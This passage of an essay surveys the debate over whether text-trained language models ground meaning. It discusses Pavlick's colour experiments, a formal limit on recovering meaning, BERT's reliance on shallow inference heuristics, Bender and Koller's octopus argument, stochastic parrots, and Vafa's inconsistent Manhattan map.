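A model could learn how colours relate to one another without learning what "red" refers to. In the interview, Pavlick calls relations "the whole point of grounding", since it is arbitrary which name goes with which colour. But in her own experiment, GPT-3 fitted the colour words to the real codes and to the rotated ones almost equally well, so it can't have identified the real codes from the relations alone. It needed the examples in the prompt, just as the person in the woods needs somebody to point. An RGB code is also text, so even a perfect score would connect words only to numbers and not to actual colours.

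*The Vector Grounding Problem* objects more generally that tying representations to one another never, by itself, ties any of them to the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that matching structures are easy to find, because almost anything matches something if there is enough freedom in how to pair things up. This worry goes back at least to a 1928 paper by Max Newman. A match with colour perception might also be a by-product of how people use words. If their use of colour words mirrors how colours look, a model that tracks only the words will match the colours too. The fastText result is consistent with this explanation.

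Williams counts a match only if the model uses it and succeeds because of it. He takes the capital-city vector as some evidence of use, since changing that vector changes the answer. Success is harder to judge. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would match what people write. Williams proposes testing which of the two a model tracks by shifting its internal geometry towards the facts or towards the word statistics in cases where they differ, and seeing which shift helps more. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital.

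Patel and Pavlick's reply is the most modest of several. A text-trained model doesn't need its words to be connected to the world already. If it has the right structure, a few examples can connect the whole set of words at once, so nobody has to teach each word separately. Their results give this some support for colours, though sixty examples for 367 names is not a tiny number.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* goes further and argues that models can already refer. It relies partly on the argument Pavlick makes with her grandmother's name, that the people who wrote the training text link a model to the things they wrote about. The paper adds that developers now train chatbots on human judgements of which answers are accurate, which favours internal states that track the facts and so gives those states the function of representing the world. Williams agrees that such training can make truth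 part of a model's task. The argument from training doesn't apply to the GPT-3 result, since Patel and Pavlick describe their models as trained only to predict text, but it would apply to most of today's chatbots. Researchers would still have to test whether a particular pattern for "red" has this function.

### A ceiling on recovering meaning

Some researchers have tried to prove limits on what text can teach. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) describes a 2021 result by Merrill and colleagues that, for some possible languages, even a perfect learner with unlimited text could not always tell whether two expressions mean the same thing. The result doesn't show that English is one of those languages.

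Cheng and Cotterell's own proof is about what a speaker means on a particular occasion. Call the intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C, which covers everything else the speaker and listener share. The uncertainty about M that remains after hearing only U splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The term H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context, and it is usually small because people mostly understand each other. The term I(M; C | U) is what the context adds to the words. If there are N possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance alone obeys

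p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − h(p)] / log(N − 1)

where h(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. If the words always settle the meaning, H(M | U) is zero and a perfect score is possible. The more the words leave to context, the lower the ceiling, and no amount of training data can raise it.

One of their tests uses a game in which a speaker sees three colour samples and describes one, as "darkish red", say, so that a listener can pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell gave models only the description and trained a decoder to recover the colour from the models' vectors. At one level of tolerance for error, the theoretical limit was 70%, and every model stayed below it. The same limit applied to models that had also learned from images.

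Language models share this limit with anyone who hears "darkish red" without seeing the samples. In the proof, context includes earlier conversation, which a chatbot normally has. The theorem limits how well anyone can guess from the words alone which red a speaker had in mind. It does not settle whether a model that learned from text can refer to red at all.

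## The dispute over whether models understand

Pavlick warns against two opposite mistakes: concluding from a good test score that a model understands language, and dismissing the models as a trick.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Pavlick's best-known warning about test scores concerns natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" implies "Tourists helped the lawyer". Google's BERT, one of the best models of its day, got 84% right on a standard set of these questions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen asked whether BERT was using shallow heuristics.

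BERT's training data gave reason to suspect that it was relying on shared words. It had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another by training on about 393,000 examples. In 2,419 of these, the second sentence used only words from the first, and in 2,158 of those the first sentence did imply the second. A model that answered "yes" whenever it found this overlap would be right on about nine in ten such pairs.

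The researchers therefore generated 30,000 new pairs from templates. In half of them a shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. These are BERT's scores where the shortcuts mislead:

| Shortcut | What it assumes | Example where it fails | BERT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies anything made from its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 16% |
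| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 4% |
| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%. Where the shortcuts led to the right answer, BERT scored 95% to 99%, so it was answering "yes" to almost everything. The questions were harder than the standard ones but not unreasonable, since three linguists got 97% right. Online workers got only 76%, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no".

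McCoy and colleagues doubted that BERT was unable to tell who had visited whom, because another researcher had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. They mostly blamed the training examples, which rarely penalised the shortcuts. When they added 30,000 training examples like those in their test, BERT's scores rose to almost 100%. When they left certain sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled some of them well but scored 0% on others, including pairs that depend on the passive voice.

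So BERT had used a shortcut to get its high score, and it probably had an ability that its low score didn't reflect. Those results are now dated, and Millière and Buckner report that modern models are sensitive to sentence structure. Even models trained only on examples with verbs right next to their subjects can match the two across many intervening words. But they also report that superficial changes to a task can still make performance collapse, so Pavlick's distrust of tests, including her own, is still relevant.

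### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of text alone could teach a model meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding is getting from e to i. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A model trained only on text is given expressions without intents, and more text only adds more expressions.

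Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, handling small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies passably with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. But when A is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. When Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

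Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on such blunders. They also explain why a model could seem to understand when it doesn't. For example, A takes "great job" as praise because people who write English normally mean something by it. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs or from interaction with people, and they don't claim that machines can never understand.

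They also argue that meaningful-looking patterns inside a network capture which words are similar, and that similarity is only "a weak reflection of actual meaning". On that view, neither the capital-city vector nor the colour result would show that a model means anything.

The weak point in Bender and Koller's argument is the claim that text contains no intents. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub and must then run a program without ever having seen a program's output. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a program should return, and that a learner equipped to recognise these tests could pick up some meaning. Ordinary writing contains similar clues, as when a novel gives a character's words and then explains what the character wanted. Bender and Koller would answer that the learner still has to know how to read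 these clues, and that a human developer supplies that ability in the case of unit tests.

### Stochastic parrots

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) looked more closely at the reader's part. Much of the paper concerns other problems with ever-larger models, such as environmental damage and biased training text. On meaning, it argues that readers form a picture of whoever wrote a text, including what the writer knows and wants, even if the writer is a stranger, and that they do the same with a model's output. But if nobody behind the output means anything, the readers have supplied the meaning themselves. On this view, the model is a "stochastic parrot" that only stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

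The mistake can hurt people. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them" in Hebrew. A real person had written the post and meant something by it, but the translation was fluent, so readers could not tell from it that his meaning had been changed.

Bender and Koller cite debunking work by McCoy and colleagues, including Pavlick, as evidence that apparent reasoning can be "a mirage". They also thank Pavlick, among others, for discussions, though this does not imply that she agrees with them. She later criticised their position.

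### A field takes sides

For his 2025 oral history in Quanta Magazine, Pavlus interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, including Pavlick, who calls this period the "understanding wars". Bender told him that she was tired of having the same argument on Twitter, and that Koller suggested a peer-reviewed paper would end it. She said it did not. The paper won a prize at the field's main conference, and Julian Michael responded with a paper-length blog post, *To Dissect an Octopus*.

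The parrots paper split the field further. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India agreed with some of its points but disliked how researchers "organized themselves for and against" it, and left Twitter because of the stress. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate, saw people she admired on opposite sides and didn't know which side to join.

Sceptics also met hostility. In late 2023 Yejin Choi reported that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits, and some people reacted "as if I'd hurt their baby". Tal Linzen, Pavlick's co-author on the 2019 study, pointed out that some people in the debate have a stake in a company that could be worth $50 billion.

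### Does Pavlick answer the argument?

In the Quanta interview, Pavlick says the "stochastic parrots" approach comes from a fear that people will credit the models with too much intelligence. She says critics correct for this by calling the whole thing "smoke and mirrors", and so overlook something new that deserves study.

This is a fair account of the motive, since "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" openly warns that people may mistake fluency for understanding. But fear doesn't make the argument wrong, and her reply doesn't explain where a model trained only on text would get the meaning that goes with each linguistic form. Motives do little to settle the dispute, because the other side may have them too. Linzen's remark about money applies to enthusiasts, and Pavlick worked part-time for Google DeepMind.

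Pavlick's 2023 article answers Bender and Koller's argument by denying that meaning has to involve communication. On Quanta Magazine's podcast in 2025, she also objected to dismissing the models as "just math", because a scientist who thinks the human mind is computational could dismiss people in the same way. That is a good reply to the claim that a computer can't think because it is a computer, but it doesn't address Bender and Koller's objection, which is about what the model learned from.

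Millière and Buckner's reply bears more directly on the parrots paper. They describe a "redescription fallacy", the mistake of inferring that because training rewards a model for predicting text, the model does nothing else. Bender, Gebru and colleagues come close to this when they infer from the training data that a model's output can't rest on "any model of the world". Researchers can check whether a network contains such a model, and the work on colours and on impossible events suggests that some networks contain at least parts of one. The parrots paper's claim that language models lack communicative intent is harder to test.

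Some philosophers think words can refer even when the speaker contributes little. According to Millière and Buckner, a 2024 paper by Mandelkern and Linzen makes a case much like Pavlick's argument from her grandmother's name. The usual version of this theory requires a speaker to intend a name to refer to whatever it referred to before, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. One philosopher rejects this requirement and argues that mechanical repetition is enough. A parrot's words would then refer, though the parrot still might not understand them.

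### The poem on the beach

Pavlick told Pavlus about a thought experiment she had recently learned of, in which the sea washes over the sand and leaves a poem. The question is whether the poem means anything. The example comes from "Against Theory", a 1982 essay by the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels. In their version, someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" in the sand, and then a wave leaves the second. Pettersson suggests that they drew on P. D. Juhl, who had written in 1980 about texts that a monkey types by accident or that erosion leaves on a rock.

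Knapp and Michaels argue that either something with intentions wrote the poem, or the marks are an accident and only look like language. Their conclusion, as *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory* quotes it, is that "meaning just is what the author intended". On this view, critics don't need a theory of how to get from a text's meaning to its author's intention, because these are the same thing.

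In *Against Theory*, a book that reprints the essay with replies, Mitchell (1985) says some critics called this nihilism. Language models have since renewed interest in the essay. *Again Theory* (2023), a Critical Inquiry forum on meaning and intent "in the Time of Stochastic Parrots", appeared ten months before Pavlick's interview.

Bender and Koller also tie meaning to intention, but less strictly. They distinguish what a speaker is trying to get across from a sentence's conventional meaning in English. By that standard, a reader could work out the conventional meaning of the words in the sand, though nobody meant anything by them.

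The wave is also a poor analogy for a language model, because the wave produces words by chance, while a model's output depends systematically on what millions of people wrote. Someone could deny that the wave's poem has any meaning and still think that a model's sentences have some.

### What an experiment can settle

"We don't need a thought experiment," Pavlick says in the interview, because researchers can now ask of a real system, "Is this thing intelligent?" Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment can be tested fairly well this way. They expected that a learner without meaning would have to memorise endless replies, so new practical problems would expose it. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa gives the example of asking in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass. A language model gets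 this right, he says, though the question presumably wasn't in its training data.

This may mean that the model has learned some meaning, or that the problem requires less meaning than it seemed to. Bender and Koller allowed for the second possibility. They wrote that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate accurately, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They could also point out that their argument doesn't cover chatbots, because companies now train them on people's judgements of their answers as well as on text.

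Even if scientists could explain how every grain of sand in the beach poem came to rest where it did, Knapp and Michaels would still say the poem has no meaning because it has no author. A complete account of a network would not change their view either. Experiments can show what structure a model has, but whether that structure is enough for meaning depends on how one defines meaning.

The literary scholar Ted Underwood (2021) replied to the parrots paper that in historical disciplines it is "far from obvious" that all meaning is intentional communication. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* goes further and takes the models' success as support for theories that treat meaning as collective. But the models' success shows only that patterns in a society's writing are enough to produce good text, and Knapp and Michaels could accept that.

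Once researchers choose a definition, though, experiments can help test whether a model meets it. For example, if a representation must be able to be wrong, researchers can look for errors in it. Millière and Buckner imagine a model that gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers can check whether the model's internal state also marks the subject as plural, then correct that state and see whether the right verb appears. If it does, that is some evidence that the model had represented the subject wrongly, rather than just producing the wrong word.

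### Without a yes or no

Pavlick responds to the dispute by offering a precise account of a model's behaviour that others can test, instead of a verdict on whether the model has meaning. "We're routing the conversation to the wrong thing," she tells Pavlus.

On the podcast, Pavlick gave examples of smaller concepts that might replace "knowing", such as making correct predictions, drawing certain inferences and behaving consistently across many situations. A model could have some of these and lack others. Which ones matter would depend on why someone is asking. She said the models may be good enough for a practical purpose but probably aren't for a deeper, existential one.

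Pavlick said she was "quite sure" that the models are not human in the intangible ways people have in mind when they ask about meaning and understanding. She also suggested that part of what people mean by "really understand" might just be being human. If so, models lack that part of understanding by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Her approach lets people who disagree about meaning work on the same experiments. Its drawback is that some questions need an answer about the whole system. Bender, Gebru and colleagues tie meaning to accountability, arguing that somebody should answer for whether a text is true. A precise account of how a model produced a false statement would help explain the error, but it would not settle who is responsible for it.

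### A map of Manhattan

Vafa's main test is consistency, one of the parts on Pavlick's list. For him, a model that understands must have a stable picture of the world that it can use in unfamiliar conditions. He and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and the routes it gave were right 99% of the time. But when they reconstructed the map its answers implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal routes through a grid of right angles.

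As with BERT, a high score was misleading. Vafa's work also adds to Pavlick's approach. She looks for a concept that researchers can isolate inside a model, while Vafa asks whether all the model's answers fit together. A model could have a usable pattern for "Central Park" and still give directions through the park on roads that don't exist.

The result comes from a model trained on street directions, so it may not apply to a chatbot with broader training. People who know their way around a city can also draw bad maps of it, so perfect consistency would be too strict a test of understanding. Even a flawless map wouldn't convince everyone that a model understands. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen says in the same article that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT isn't.

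### Capability since April 2024

In April 2024, Pavlick said that the models were "not human-level" and that their way of solving problems was "not as intelligent as it seems". In 2025 she still found them not good enough to write up the minutes of a faculty meeting. As of December 2026, leading models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. As a description of what models can do, "not human-level" is out of date in many fields.

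Sceptics can no longer rely on the models failing at hard tasks, but success at those tasks doesn't show how a model reaches its answers or whether its words mean anything. Bender and Koller's definition comes closest to linking success with meaning, because it defines understanding an expression as recovering what the speaker wanted. A model that turns a vague request into the program its user had in mind has done something very like that. Knapp and Michaels would still ask whether the model intended anything by what it wrote.
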